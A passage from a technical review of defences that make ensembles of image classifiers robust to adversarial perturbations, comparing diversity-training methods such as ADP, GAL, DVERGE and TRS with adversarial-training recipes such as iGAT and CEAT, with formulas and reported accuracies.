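In *DVERGE*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tested ordinary ensembles of eight ResNet-20s, a small convolutional design, against a stronger attack that ran 50 steps of PGD from five random starts. At the same budget of 0.02, accuracy was 0%. Strauss and colleagues used different networks, but the difference in design is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

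Two of Strauss and colleagues' findings hold up better: ensembles raise accuracy on clean images, and an adversarial example built against one member often fails to fool the rest. The iterated attack on a single bagged network reduced that network's accuracy to 12.8%, while the ensemble still had 56.2%.

### Varying seeds, data and designs

How different separately trained networks are depends on what varies between them. Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, measured this by counting attacks. For a given picture and a pool of M networks, they define systemic adversarial robustness (SAR) as

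SAR = k / M

where k is the smallest number of altered versions of the picture that together fool at least a chosen share of the pool. If three versions are enough to fool 17 of 20 networks, SAR at 85% coverage is 3/20, or 0.15. A low value means that a few perturbations work on nearly every network. If no set of perturbations reaches the chosen share, SAR is 1.

Finding the smallest set is computationally intractable in general, so Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues estimate its size step by step. They run PGD on the average loss of all the networks in the pool, set aside the ones it fools, and attack the remaining networks in the same way until they reach the target. The estimate can be too high, because a better attack or a better choice of perturbations might reach the target with fewer perturbations.

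They built three pools of 20 handwritten-digit classifiers:

- In the least varied pool, all the networks had the same design and training data, and only the random starting weights differed.
- In the middle pool, the training samples, image distortions and other training settings also differed.
- In the most varied pool, the designs differed too. Sixteen of the networks were convolutional and four were simple networks with one hidden layer.

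At a budget of 0.05, an attacker needed substantially more distinct attacks against the most varied pool than against the others, and the pool kept its advantage at larger budgets. This supports the idea that variety protects, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of variety. The other two pools contained only the simple design, so the varied pool's convolutional networks may have been harder to fool individually as well as different from one another.

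Another experiment separates the two explanations better. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues trained all 20 networks in the varied pool further on 240,000 digits labelled by a single "teacher" network. The number of attacks needed to fool 85% of the pool fell substantially, although attacks on individual networks succeeded about as often as before. The networks had come to share more of their weaknesses, which is a reason to avoid training every member of an ensemble on one network's labels.

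A pool of networks becomes an ensemble once there is a rule for combining their outputs. If the members vote, an attacker needs a single perturbation that fools more than half of them. A fooled minority can still decide the result if the ensemble averages probabilities and that minority is very confident.

Varying the designs helped much less on CIFAR-10 in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training* (Kariyappa and Qureshi, 2019). Under the strongest of five transfer attacks at a budget of 0.03, an ensemble of five ordinary ResNet-20s had 8.6% accuracy, and an ensemble of five ordinary networks of four different designs had 10.6%. The attacker built the examples on a separately trained ensemble with the same mix of designs, and so had a close counterpart of every member. An attacker who could not guess the designs might do worse, but a defence that relies on such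 secrecy is fragile.

### Rewarding different predictions

If ordinary training leaves the members too similar, they can be trained together with an extra loss term that rewards differences, a method called diversity training. The main question is which differences to reward. The term should not reward disagreement about the correct label, since that would make the members less accurate.

Adaptive diversity promoting (ADP), a method from Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, makes the members differ in the probabilities they give to the wrong classes. For K members it minimises

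Σₖ L(Fᵏ, y) − α · H(F̄) − β · log det(MᵀM)

The first term is the sum of the members' ordinary losses, where Fᵏ is the set of probabilities from member k. H(F̄) is the entropy of the averaged prediction, which is high when the probability is widely spread. The last term measures diversity. To form the matrix M, ADP takes each member's probabilities for the wrong classes, scales them to a vector of length 1 and uses that vector as a column. For two members, the determinant is 1 − cos²θ, where θ is the angle between their vectors. It is 0 if both members divide probability among the wrong classes in the same proportions, and 1 if they assign it to entirely different wrong classes.

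The entropy term is needed because a member network could otherwise give the correct class a probability of 1, leaving no probability to spread over the wrong classes. Pang and colleagues prove that without the entropy term, the diversity term has no effect on the optimal solution.

Their formulas also give that solution when both terms are active. With three members, ten classes and their value of α = 2, each member gives the correct class a probability of about 0.59 and divides the rest among three wrong classes, to which the other members assign zero. For a picture of a dog, one member might give about 0.14 each to "car", "frog" and "ship", while the other two members take three each of the remaining six classes. The method is called adaptive because this division can change from one picture to the next.

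Pang and colleagues argue that an attacker must raise one wrong class above the correct one, and that this is harder when the ensemble's members favour different wrong classes. On clean CIFAR-10 images, training the members to differ in this way raised each one's error rate from about 8.5% to 9.5%, but the error rate of the three-member ensemble fell slightly, from 6.78% to 6.56%. Training took only about 10% longer. Under ten steps of PGD at a budget of 0.01, the ensemble's accuracy rose from 23.4% to 48.4%.

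The weak point of the argument is that two networks can spread their leftover probability differently and still be fooled by the same pixel changes. Yang and colleagues found that 60–70% of the adversarial examples built on one ADP member also fooled another. Their stronger PGD attack on a whole three-member ADP ensemble reduced its accuracy to 9.3% at a perturbation budget of 0.01. They note that an earlier re-evaluation had also found such ensembles highly non-robust.

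### Rewarding different gradients

Kariyappa and Qureshi target the pixel changes more directly. If the gradients of two members' losses point the same way, one perturbation raises both losses. The cosine of the angle between the gradients measures how closely they align. It is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. In the linear example above, any two members have a cosine of about 0.2, which comes entirely from the shared part of their weights.

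Their gradient alignment loss (GAL) adds a penalty to the average loss of the N members:

(1/N) Σᵢ L(Fⁱ, y) + λ · log Σₐ﹤ᵦ exp( cos(gₐ, gᵦ) )

Here gₐ and gᵦ are the gradients of members a and b with respect to the image, and the second sum covers every pair. The logarithm of a sum of exponentials smoothly approximates the largest cosine in the ensemble, so the penalty is most sensitive to the most similar pair.

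The method requires a change to the networks' activation function. Most convolutional networks use ReLU, which outputs zero for every negative input and has a gradient of zero there. The gradients for the picture then contain many zeros, so the products in the cosine become zero and provide little signal for training. Kariyappa and Qureshi instead used leaky ReLU, which keeps a small slope for negative inputs.

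Five-member ensembles were tested against transfer attacks on CIFAR-10. For the ensemble of ResNet-20s, accuracy under the strongest attack at a budget of 0.03 rose from 8.6% to 50.0%, while clean accuracy fell from 88.9% to 84.0%. For the ensemble of mixed designs, accuracy under attack rose from 10.6% to 42.4%, and clean accuracy fell by only 1.5 points. At three times the budget, accuracy under the strongest attack was 11.7% for the ResNet-20 ensemble and 7.1% for the mixed ensemble.

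Geometry limits how far GAL can separate the networks' gradients. Two gradients can point in opposite directions, but five cannot all oppose one another, because the largest cosine between any two of N gradients is never below −1/(N − 1). The penalty also acts only on gradients at training pictures and noisy copies of them, so it does not directly control how the gradient turns as an attacker alters a picture within the budget. When Yang and colleagues trained three networks with GAL, more than 80% of the adversarial examples built on either of two members fooled the other.

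### Training on each other's weaknesses

DVERGE, the method that Yang and colleagues developed, uses the account of non-robust features by Ilyas and colleagues. It extracts the patterns that one member relies on and trains the other members to ignore them. The members first go through ordinary training, and then each step works as follows:

1. Take a training picture x, for example of a dog, and an unrelated picture xₛ with label yₛ, for example of a lorry.
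2. For each member j, use PGD to search for a picture x′ⱼ that stays within a budget of the lorry but produces nearly the same signals as the dog in one of the member's layers. In symbols, x′ⱼ minimises ‖fⱼ(z) − fⱼ(x)‖² over all pictures z with ‖z − xₛ‖∞ ≤ ε, where fⱼ is the output of that layer.
3. Train every other member i to label the result a lorry, by lowering Σⱼ≠ᵢ Lᵢ(x′ⱼ, yₛ).

A person still sees a lorry in x′ⱼ, but member j classifies it as a dog because of non-robust features that this member relies on. The other members learn to give those features no weight. This is repeated for every member, so any two members come to rely on different non-robust features.

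This method resembles adversarial training, except that each member learns from attacks on the other members instead of on itself. A member can lower its loss by using non-robust features that the others do not use. Yang and colleagues attribute the higher clean accuracy to this.

Within a three-member ensemble, only 3–6% of the adversarial examples that fooled one member also fooled another at a budget of 0.03, by far the lowest rate of the three methods. But in one five-member ensemble, trained with a larger budget in the second step, 79% of the examples built on the second member fooled the fourth, and 48% of those built on the fourth fooled the second. Yang and colleagues do not explain this. One possible reason is that the supply of useful non-robust features is limited, so some members end up with the same ones.

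DVERGE also needs a lot of computation. On one graphics processor, three ResNet-20s took 1 hour to train normally, 2 hours with ADP, 7.5 with GAL, 10.5 with DVERGE and 11.5 with adversarial training. DVERGE, the best of these diversity methods, saves little training time compared with adversarial training, and like any ensemble it has to run several networks on every image.

### Transfer attacks on the whole ensemble

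Low transfer between members should make the ensemble hard to fool with adversarial examples built on other models. Yang and colleagues tested this by building 30 adversarial versions of each of 1,000 test pictures, using three substitute ensembles, several attack methods and two losses. They counted a picture as correct only if the target classified all 30 versions correctly. The table gives their results for ensembles of five ResNet-20s. In the last column, the attacker trained the substitutes with the same defence as the target.

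| Training | Clean | Budget 0.01 | Budget 0.03 | Budget 0.03, same defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.9% | 9.4% | 0% | – |
| ADP | 93.2% | 21.8% | 0% | 1.6% |
| GAL | 91.1% | 78.3% | 33.3% | 9.2% |
| DVERGE | 91.9% | 83.8% | 55.0% | 26.7% |
| Adversarial training | 78.6% | 77.8% | 73.8% | – |

DVERGE loses only 2 points of clean accuracy, compared with 15 for adversarial training. At the 0.01 budget, it is more accurate than adversarial training on both clean and attacked images, so the case for differing networks is strong against an outsider who can make only very small changes. At 0.03, the choice depends on how often attacks occur. By these figures, DVERGE makes fewer mistakes overall if transfer attacks alter less than about 41% of the images.

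That calculation favours DVERGE in two ways. First, it assumes that the attacker uses ordinary substitute models. An attacker who knows the defence and trains a copy of it halves DVERGE's accuracy at the 0.03 budget, to 26.7%. Second, it uses ResNet-20s, which are very small. Mądry and colleagues found that adversarial training needs large networks, so the clean accuracy of adversarial training is unusually low here. The figures also do not apply to an attacker who has the weights. Under such an attack at the same budget, the accuracy of a five-member DVERGE ensemble was 5.2%.

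As the ensemble grew from three to eight members, accuracy under transfer attacks from ordinary substitutes, with perturbations of size 0.03, rose from 51.0% to 65.0% for DVERGE but fell from 39.8% to 21.7% for GAL. GAL's clean accuracy rose from 88.3% to 92.4%. Gradients may be harder to keep apart in a larger ensemble, which would make GAL's members more like ordinary networks.

### Keeping gradients apart across the budget

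GAL's limited success raises the question of when different gradients prevent transfer. *TRS* (2021) gives a mathematical answer for two networks, F and G, using two quantities. The gradient similarity S is the largest cosine, over all pictures and labels, between the two networks' loss gradients. The smoothness constant β limits how fast a network's loss gradient can change, so its values at two pictures a distance d apart differ by at most βd. A smooth network has a small β, and a linear loss has β = 0.

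For an attack that aims at a particular wrong label, with a limit ε on the Euclidean length of the perturbation, the probability that it succeeds on both networks is at most

(ξ_F + ξ_G) / ( ℓ_min − εB(1 + √((1 + S)/2)) − βε² )

provided the bottom line is positive. Here ξ_F and ξ_G are the networks' average losses on clean pictures, B is the largest possible size of a gradient, and ℓ_min is the smallest loss that either network assigns to the attacker's label before the attack. A higher ℓ_min means that the attacker has further to go.

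If S is the cosine of the angle between two gradients, √((1 + S)/2) is the cosine of half that angle. An attacker who wants to harm both networks equally moves the image in the direction halfway between the gradients. The attack keeps its full strength on both networks if the gradients coincide, 71% on each if they are at right angles, and none only if they are opposite. With K gradients at right angles to one another, it keeps 1/√K of its strength on each network, the same rate at which the private weaknesses cancelled out in the linear example. Different gradients therefore weaken a joint attack, but not by much when the ensemble has only two or three members.

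The last term, βε², covers what happens away from the original picture. If β is large, gradients that are perpendicular at the original picture may line up a short distance away, where a multi-step attack can find them. Suppose the average losses add up to 0.4, ℓ_min is 5 and εB is 1. With S = 0 and βε² = 2.5, the limit on transfer is about 50%. Reducing βε² to 0.5 lowers the limit to 14%. If βε² stayed at 0.5 but the gradients were identical, the limit would be 16%, so smoothness matters far more than the angle in this example.

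The formula is more a guide to design than a guarantee for real networks, because S, B and β are worst cases over every possible input. If two networks have the same gradient on even one image, S equals 1.

The resulting training method, also called TRS, adds a penalty for each pair of members:

λₐ · |cos(g_F, g_G)| + λᵦ · max over x̂ of ( ‖∇L_F(x̂)‖ + ‖∇L_G(x̂)‖ )

Because of the absolute value, the penalty is lowest when the gradients are at right angles, whereas GAL's is lowest when they are opposite. *TRS* argues that opposite gradients would make the members contradict each other. The second part of the penalty discourages large gradients, which tends to make the networks smoother. It applies at the worst point x̂ within a set distance of the picture, which PGD finds during training.

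Experiments with parts of the method left out support the theory. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy under white-box attacks at a budget of 0.01 for PGD and 0.02 for both attacks:

| Training | FGSM, 0.02 | PGD, 0.01 | PGD, 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient angles only | 56.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Angles, and small gradients at the picture itself | 35.8% | 15.7% | 0.5% |
| Full TRS | 44.2% | 50.5% | 15.1% |
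| DVERGE | 63.8% | 37.1% | 10.5% |

Training on the angles alone looks successful against FGSM and fails completely against PGD, which is a typical sign of gradient masking.

Full TRS also did better against transfer attacks with large budgets. At a budget of 0.06, it kept more than 25% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while all the other ensembles in the comparison were below 6%. At very small budgets, it did about as well as DVERGE.

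Differences between the members account for only part of these gains. Penalising large gradients around each picture also makes each member harder to fool by itself, much as adversarial training does. *TRS* reports that this penalty contributed slightly more to robustness than the part of the method that deals with the angles between gradients. The success of TRS is therefore weaker evidence than DVERGE's low transfer rates for the original idea that networks can protect one another while staying individually fragile.

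### Smoothness, learning rates and the choice of attack

Zimmer and Karame reach an apparently opposite conclusion about smoothness. They varied ordinary training settings, such as the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet for single networks, ensembles, and systems in which several machines share training and classification. Lower learning rates improved robustness to transfer attacks by up to 64%, while higher ones improved robustness to query-based attacks by up to 28%. Both trends held for ensembles, so averaging did not remove the conflict between the two kinds of robustness.

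Their explanation is that higher learning rates produce smoother networks. On a smooth network, a query-based attacker has to make a larger change to the image to alter the label, and may run out of queries or exceed the perturbation budget. But the substitutes that transfer attackers use are typically smooth too, so adversarial examples made on them work better on a smooth target than on a less smooth one, whose gradients differ more from the substitute's.

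Zimmer and Karame adapt the bound in *TRS*. In their version, a less smooth target raises the limit on transfer if nothing else changes, so their argument depends on gradient similarity also falling by enough to outweigh this effect. Both results can be right, because TRS directly controls the angle between its members' gradients while making the members smooth, whereas changing the learning rate changes smoothness and similarity together.

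The best setting for an ensemble depends on the attacker, which makes it difficult to choose one in practice. Zimmer and Karame searched for settings that help against both kinds of attack and found good compromises. The systems spread over several machines benefited most.

Their results also complicate the comparison between diversity methods. Yang and colleagues trained the ADP and GAL ensembles with the Adam optimiser at a learning rate of 0.001, as those methods' designers had done. They trained the ordinary and DVERGE ensembles with standard gradient descent, both on the same schedule starting at 0.1. Learning rates for the two optimisers are not directly comparable, but if such settings can change robustness to transfer attacks this much, some of the gap between DVERGE and the older methods may come from the settings rather than from how the methods measure diversity.

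## The case for training an ensemble adversarially

Ensembles of differing networks fail against an attacker who has the weights, while adversarial training lowers clean accuracy. Supporters of combining the two defences argue that each addresses a problem the other cannot. Averaging cancels many weaknesses particular to single members and recovers some clean accuracy, and adversarial training also penalises the weaknesses that all members share.

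Another argument is that adversarial training needs large networks, and an ensemble can divide the work among several small ones. In the 2022 method *Synergy-of-Experts*, each member learns to resist the attacks in its own "vulnerability area", while the others cover the rest. For each image, the system uses the most confident member's prediction instead of an average, so it can be right even if only one member is.

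Researchers have combined the defences in several ways, some with confusingly similar names. The recipes differ mainly in which network the training attack targets and whose loss the training lowers:

| Recipe | Target of the training attack | Loss that training lowers | Networks used at test time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate adversarial training | Each member alone | Each member's own | All members |
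| Joint adversarial training | The averaged output | That of the averaged output | All members |
| "Ensemble adversarial training" | Other, fixed networks and the network itself | One network's | One |
| Interactive global adversarial training (iGAT) | The combined output | Each member's own, on its share of the attacked pictures | All members |
| Collaborative ensemble adversarial training (CEAT) | The averaged output | Each member's own, with more weight where the others disagree | All members |

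### Separate training

In separate adversarial training, each member starts from different random weights and trains against attacks on itself. The members meet only at test time. For K members, this minimises the average of

(1/K) Σₖ max over δₖ of L(fₖ(x + δₖ), y)

where fₖ is member k's prediction and δₖ the worst change for that member. Joint adversarial training instead minimises the average of

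max over δ of L( (1/K) Σₖ fₖ(x + δ), y )

The ensemble's worst-case loss is never larger than the average of its members' separate worst-case losses. With cross-entropy, the loss of the averaged prediction is at most the average of the members' losses. The attacker also has to use the same change δ on every member, which cannot raise any member's loss above what that member's own worst change would produce. Joint training therefore lowers the ensemble's worst-case loss directly, whereas separate training lowers only an upper bound on it.

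Having to use the same change against every member may not hinder an attacker much. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) tests this with small ResNet-20 networks, each trained separately on CIFAR-10 against L2 attacks. The system picks one member at random for each image instead of averaging, so any gain must come from the members' different weaknesses. Each network had about 62% robust accuracy alone, and combining eight added less than 3%. Averaging may add more, because it also smooths out errors in the predictions.

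Ensemble members trained at the same time still train independently if they share no weights and the loss is the sum of their own losses. As Pang and colleagues point out, each member then gets the same updates as it would alone.

### Joint training

Grefenstette, Stanforth and colleagues (2018), in *Strength in Numbers*, treat the whole ensemble as one network. They start the members from different random weights and then repeat these steps:

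1. Take a batch of 128 training pictures and add a little random noise to each.
2. Attack the pictures for seven steps within a budget of 8/255, following the gradient of the loss on the members' averaged probabilities.
3. Compute the loss on the averaged probabilities twice, for the clean pictures and for the attacked ones, and add the two.
4. Update every member's weights to lower this sum.

The members can specialise because only the average has to be right. Let pₖ be the probability that member k gives to the correct label. The loss is −ln of the mean of these probabilities, and its gradient with respect to member k's weights θₖ is

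(pₖ / Σⱼ pⱼ) · ∇θₖ(−ln pₖ)

This is the gradient of member k's own loss, multiplied by member k's share of the total probability that the members give the correct label. Suppose three members give the correct label a probability of 0.9 and the fourth gives it 0.01. The fourth member's share is 0.01/2.71, or about 0.4%, so it gets almost no correction. If the loss were the mean of the four members' own losses, the factor would be 25%. With joint training, a member can therefore remain wrong on pictures that the others already classify correctly, and its capacity can be used for other pictures.

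In the experiment, ensemble members did specialise. The members of a four-network ensemble had only 49% to 79% clean accuracy when tested alone, but 87.6% together. Grefenstette and colleagues suggest that each member is more confident on the images it classifies well and so has more influence on the average, though they did not test this. They attribute their ensembles' robustness to joint training, because two networks trained jointly kept 52% accuracy under 500 steps of PGD, compared with 47% for two trained separately.

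This dependence between members can also do harm. Jeffares, Crabbé and colleagues (2023), in *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion*, studied joint training without attacks, starting from the identity

ensemble loss = average member loss − diversity

When an ensemble averages its members' probabilities and is trained with cross-entropy, diversity is the average of ln(p̄/pₖ), where pₖ is the probability member k gives the correct label and p̄ is the mean of the pₖ. If two members give the correct label probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, their average loss is 0.65 and the ensemble's loss is 0.51, so diversity is 0.14. Joint training rewards such disagreement even without an added diversity term.

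Jointly trained members can disagree without changing the ensemble's average output, by shifting their own outputs in opposite directions so that the shifts cancel. Jeffares and colleagues call this collusion, and found that the resulting diversity did not carry over to new images. On ImageNet, separate training beat joint training in all eight of their comparisons. An ensemble of five ResNet-18s had 68.1% accuracy when trained separately and 62.7% when trained jointly. These experiments did not measure robust accuracy, but they are a reason to compare any jointly trained ensemble with a separately trained one.

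### Training one network on other networks' attacks

*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) proposed a method that, despite its name, produces a single network. The other networks only supply adversarial images during training. The method was meant to fix a failure of single-step adversarial training, which researchers then used on ImageNet because multi-step attacks required too much computation.

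A network can achieve a low loss on single-step attacks either by becoming robust or by developing a loss that curves so sharply around each training image that a single gradient step points in a poor direction. In the second case, the attack used in training becomes weak, but strong adversarial examples still exist.

Tramèr and colleagues found the second outcome in an Inception v3, a convolutional network, trained on single-step attacks with a budget of 16/256:

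- Its accuracy was 73.4% under a white-box single-step attack, but only 63.7% when the same attack used an undefended network of another design.
- When the white-box attacker took a small random step before the gradient step, accuracy fell to 35.2%. Two gradient steps without the random one left it at 41.7%, so the gradient at the original picture was a worse guide than a random direction.
- Adversarial examples built on this network were unusually weak against undefended networks too. Training had spoiled the attack itself, instead of teaching the network to resist it.

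Ensemble adversarial training generates some of its adversarial examples on fixed networks trained beforehand. The network being trained cannot weaken those attacks by distorting its own loss surface. For each batch, the method randomly picks either one of the fixed networks or the current network, then replaces half the images with single-step adversarial examples generated on it.

For the main test, they trained an Inception ResNet v2, a larger convolutional network. They then ran 20 transfer attacks from three networks that had played no part in training. The table gives ImageNet accuracy at a budget of 16/256:

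| Training | Clean | White-box, single step | Most successful transfer attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.4% | 49.3% | 55.6% |
| Single-step adversarial training | 80.2% | 78.6% | 65.5% |
| Attacks from several networks | 79.8% | 74.0% | 73.0% |

The method lowered clean accuracy by 0.6 points and improved accuracy under the strongest transfer attack by 17.4 points over ordinary training. Most of the benefit seems to come from having at least one outside source of attacks. When Tramèr and colleagues added a third fixed network to the two used for an Inception v3, accuracy under the strongest transfer attack rose by only 0.6 points. Accuracy under the white-box single-step attack fell by 13.3 points because the network was trained on fewer attacks against itself.

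The method gave no real protection against stronger white-box attacks. Attacks that used several steps, or began with a random step, succeeded about as often as they did against the network with plain single-step adversarial training. Better transfer attacks later weakened the black-box result. In a note added in April 2020, Tramèr and colleagues report that the best of these attacks reduced the accuracy of the Inception ResNet v2 to 22% at a perturbation size of 16/255. They consider the method superseded by many-step adversarial training, which had by then become feasible on ImageNet.

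According to the same note, single-step training can work if the attack starts from a random point and the developer tunes the step size and stops training early. It is still easy to get wrong, as shown by the two single-step methods that had 0% accuracy under AutoAttack in 2025.

### Several source networks for deepfake detectors

Using several source networks still helps in some settings. Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026) tested this in *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* on five detectors that classify pictures of faces as real or manipulated. They trained each detector on 80% clean and 20% attacked pictures. They made the attacked pictures using either the detector's own design or several designs, at a budget of 9/255.

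The table gives the share of attacked pictures that the detectors misclassified when the attacker used a detector of another design. Each figure is an average over the FGSM, PGD and FPBA attacks. FPBA also alters the picture's frequency patterns. In the last column, the test pictures came from a dataset not used to train the detectors.

| Attacked pictures used in training | Same dataset | Different dataset |
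|---|---|---|
| None | 68.7% | 55.8% |
| PGD, own design | 34.2% | 59.9% |
| PGD, several designs | 14.4% | 54.1% |
| FGSM, own design | 37.1% | 66.0% |
| FGSM, several designs | 25.1% | 55.7% |
| All three attacks, own design | 20.1% | 60.8% |
| All three attacks, several designs | 6.2% | 57.0% |

On the same dataset, using several sources more than halved the success of attacks on PGD-trained detectors. On the other dataset, adversarial training with the detector's own design made attacks more successful, and using several sources did little more than reverse that increase. Some of the misclassifications there are ordinary mistakes, since the detectors were much less reliable on that dataset even without an attack.

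The gains on the same dataset probably overstate the protection against a determined attacker. Serrano and colleagues generated every test attack using undefended detectors of the same five designs they had used to generate the training attacks, whereas Tramèr and colleagues held some networks back for testing. An attacker who copied the defence, or who had the defended detector's weights, might do much better.

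### Sharing attacks among the members

*Understanding and Improving Ensemble Adversarial Defense* (Deng and Mu, 2023) explicitly trains ensemble members to specialise. Its method, iGAT, further trains an ensemble already trained with another defence. It uses PGD to attack the ensemble's combined output, then assigns each attacked image to one member to train on. A member is more likely to receive an image if it already gives the correct label a high probability.

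To assign a picture, iGAT ranks the N members by that probability. The member with rank r receives the picture with probability 2^(N−r)/(2^N − 1). In an ensemble of eight, the best member has a 50.2% chance, the next 25.1%, and the worst 0.4%. Like the gradient in joint training, this favours members that are already doing well on the picture. When the ensemble gets a picture wrong, iGAT adds a penalty meant to lower the highest probability that any member gives to a wrong label.

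Tests of alternative rules support favouring the best member when assigning pictures. Deng and Mu applied iGAT to an ensemble trained with ADP, the method that makes members favour different wrong classes. Under 20 steps of PGD at 8/255, accuracy rose from 39.6% to 46.3%. It reached 42.6% when they assigned pictures at random, 41.3% when they favoured the worst member, and 42.3% when they removed the additional penalty. Random assignment produced nearly half the gain, so the choice of member accounts for only part of it.

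### The theorem behind iGAT

Deng and Mu also prove that two networks can do better than one on what they call ambiguous pairs. These are two pictures from different classes that are so similar that a network's probability for any class differs by at most 1/J between them, where J is a constant above 2. The theorem states that, on such pairs, the average of two networks makes fewer errors in expectation than a single network. It makes these assumptions:

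- The networks are plain fully connected ones, with limits on their weights and on how sharply their loss curves.
- A network that gets one picture of a pair right gives its label a probability of at least 0.5 + 1/J. It mislabels the other picture with a probability of at most 0.5 + 1/J.
- The network's success rate on these pictures is at least 42.5%.
- When a network chooses a class, it gives little probability to the classes outside the pair.

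A single network cannot get both pictures right. If it gives the first picture's label a probability of at least 0.5 + 1/J, it must give the same label at least 0.5 on the second picture, where that label is wrong. In the paper's example of a two-network ensemble, one network gives the correct labels probabilities of 0.90 and 0.36, and the other gives them 0.37 and 0.89. Each network gets one picture wrong, but the ensemble's averages are 0.635 and 0.625, so it gets both right.

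The threshold follows from counting cases. Let q be the chance that a network gets a particular picture of the pair right. The network never gets both right, so its expected error rate is 1 − q. Two independent networks are right about different pictures with probability 2q², and the ensemble then makes no error. They are right about the same picture with probability 2q², and the ensemble then gets one picture wrong. Even if the ensemble gets both pictures wrong in every other case, its expected error rate is at most 1 − 3q², which is below 1 − q when q is more than one third. In the proof, q = p − p²/2, where p is the success rate, so p = 42.5% corresponds to q of about one third.

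The theorem applies to errors on fixed images, not to the worst-case loss over the changes an attacker could make. Its connection with attacks is indirect. Adversarial training flattens the loss, which makes similar images from different classes harder to tell apart, and a second network can help distinguish them.

The proof's assumptions are also demanding. It assumes that the two networks succeed independently, although networks trained on the same pictures share weaknesses. Deng and Mu measured members' success rates of 41.9% to 51.0% on attacked CIFAR-10 pictures, mostly above the threshold. But in the three iGAT ensembles they examined, 20% to 50% of the members' correct predictions had a probability below 0.5, which the theorem rules out for ambiguous pairs. The proof is better read as an illustration of how specialists can help each other than as an explanation of the experimental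 results.

### What iGAT adds under AutoAttack

Deng and Mu tested iGAT on ensembles of eight ResNet-20s with averaged predictions. They started from four existing methods, including CLDL, which makes both the predictions and the gradients of the members differ. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy, with AutoAttack at a budget of 8/255:

| Starting method | Clean, before | Clean, with iGAT | AutoAttack, before | AutoAttack, with iGAT |
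|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADP | 82.1% | 85.0% | 35.5% | 40.4% |
| DVERGE | 85.1% | 85.5% | 39.2% | 39.5% |
| CLDL | 84.2% | 85.1% | 37.0% | 37.1% |
| *Synergy-of-Experts* | 82.2% | 81.1% | 32.7% | 34.5% |

Only the ADP ensemble improved by more than 2 points. The "up to 17%" improvement in the paper's abstract is relative and corresponds to ADP's 6.6-point gain under PGD.

These starting ensembles had almost certainly been adversarially trained in some form already. Deng and Mu describe training on attacked images only for *Synergy-of-Experts*, but ordinary ADP and DVERGE ensembles do far worse than these under white-box attacks. In Yang and colleagues' tests, a three-member ADP ensemble had less than 10% accuracy at a budget only a third as large. *Learning from Peers*, a later comparison by Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), states that its ADP ensemble was trained on attacks against the whole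 ensemble, and reports 36.1% accuracy under AutoAttack, close to the 35.5% here. If the starting ensembles were adversarially trained, the table shows the gain from adding iGAT to that training and doesn't show how much adversarial training itself helps an ensemble.

The comparison under AutoAttack includes no single adversarially trained network, so it cannot show whether using an ensemble helped. Mądry and colleagues' network, which is much larger, had 44.0% accuracy under the same attack, more than any of these ensembles. Deng and Mu did compare the improved ADP ensemble with one adversarially trained ResNet-18 under PGD, and the ensemble had the higher accuracy, 46.3% against 38.3%. But that ResNet-18 was a weak baseline, because Zhang and colleagues had reached 50.6% with a ResNet-18 and TRADES in 2019, also under 20 steps of PGD and with similar clean accuracy.

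### Concentrating on pictures where one vote decides

Collaborative ensemble adversarial training (CEAT), which Li and colleagues propose, focuses each member's training on pictures where the other members disagree, because its prediction is more likely to change the ensemble's result there. Suppose an ensemble has three members, a, b and c. If b and c agree on a picture, a can rarely change the result. If one is right and the other is wrong, a's prediction decides it.

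Every member trains on attacks against the whole ensemble but has its own loss. For member a, CEAT adds this term to the usual cross-entropy loss on the attacked picture x̃:

μ · exp(μ · |h_b(x̃) − h_c(x̃)|) · |f_a(x̃) − f_a(x)|²

Here h_b and h_c are the probabilities that the other members give to the correct label, and f_a(x) is member a's prediction on the clean picture. The last factor penalises any change in a's prediction under attack. With μ = 5, the exponential is 1 if h_b and h_c are equal and about 55 if they differ by 0.8. A similar term, with its own constant λ, penalises errors on clean pictures where b and c disagree.

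Li and colleagues tested ensembles of three ResNet-20s on CIFAR-10 with four white-box evaluations: 20-step PGD, the same attack with momentum, the Carlini–Wagner attack and AutoAttack. The table gives some results at a budget of 0.031. FASTEN was the most robust of the earlier methods in their comparison.

| Training | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADP | 84.2% | 46.0% | 36.1% |
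| DVERGE | 85.4% | 48.7% | 44.3% |
| FASTEN | 81.2% | 51.4% | 47.7% |
| Attacks on the ensemble, without CEAT's new terms | 85.5% | 56.4% | – |
| CEAT, set for clean accuracy (λ = 5, μ = 1) | 89.1% | 52.1% | 46.7% |
| CEAT, set for robustness (λ = 1, μ = 5) | 85.7% | 59.3% | 51.8% |

Most of CEAT's lead over FASTEN under PGD comes from plain training on attacks against the ensemble, with a separate loss for each member. That training alone beat FASTEN by 4.9 points, and CEAT's new terms added another 2.9. Li and colleagues attribute part of the advantage over ADP to giving each member its own optimiser. That seems unlikely to matter by itself, because standard optimisers update each weight from its own gradients whether or not the members share an optimiser. The ADP ensemble also used a different type of optimiser, a different learning rate and a diversity term, any of which could explain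 the gap.

The published breakdown covers only PGD and its momentum version, so it is also unclear how much the new terms help against stronger attacks. A higher μ improved accuracy under those two attacks but slightly reduced it under the Carlini–Wagner attack and AutoAttack. The full method still reached 51.8% under AutoAttack, which is remarkably high for three such small networks and only 1.3 points below the much larger TRADES network in Croce and Hein's re-test. It reached about 53% with four ResNet-20s or with three networks of different depths. These figures are so far above those of similar ensembles that another group should confirm them, preferably with an attack designed for CEAT.

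## Do ensembles withstand attacks aimed at the whole ensemble?

Many ensembles have done well in their designers' own tests. This is either because the members' disagreement leaves no perturbation within the budget that fools the ensemble, or because it only makes such perturbations harder to find. Only the first is real protection. A stronger attack helps to tell the two apart, because it can find perturbations that a weaker attack missed.

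### Why the attacker needs only one perturbation

To an attacker who has the weights, an averaged ensemble is just another network. The average of K members,

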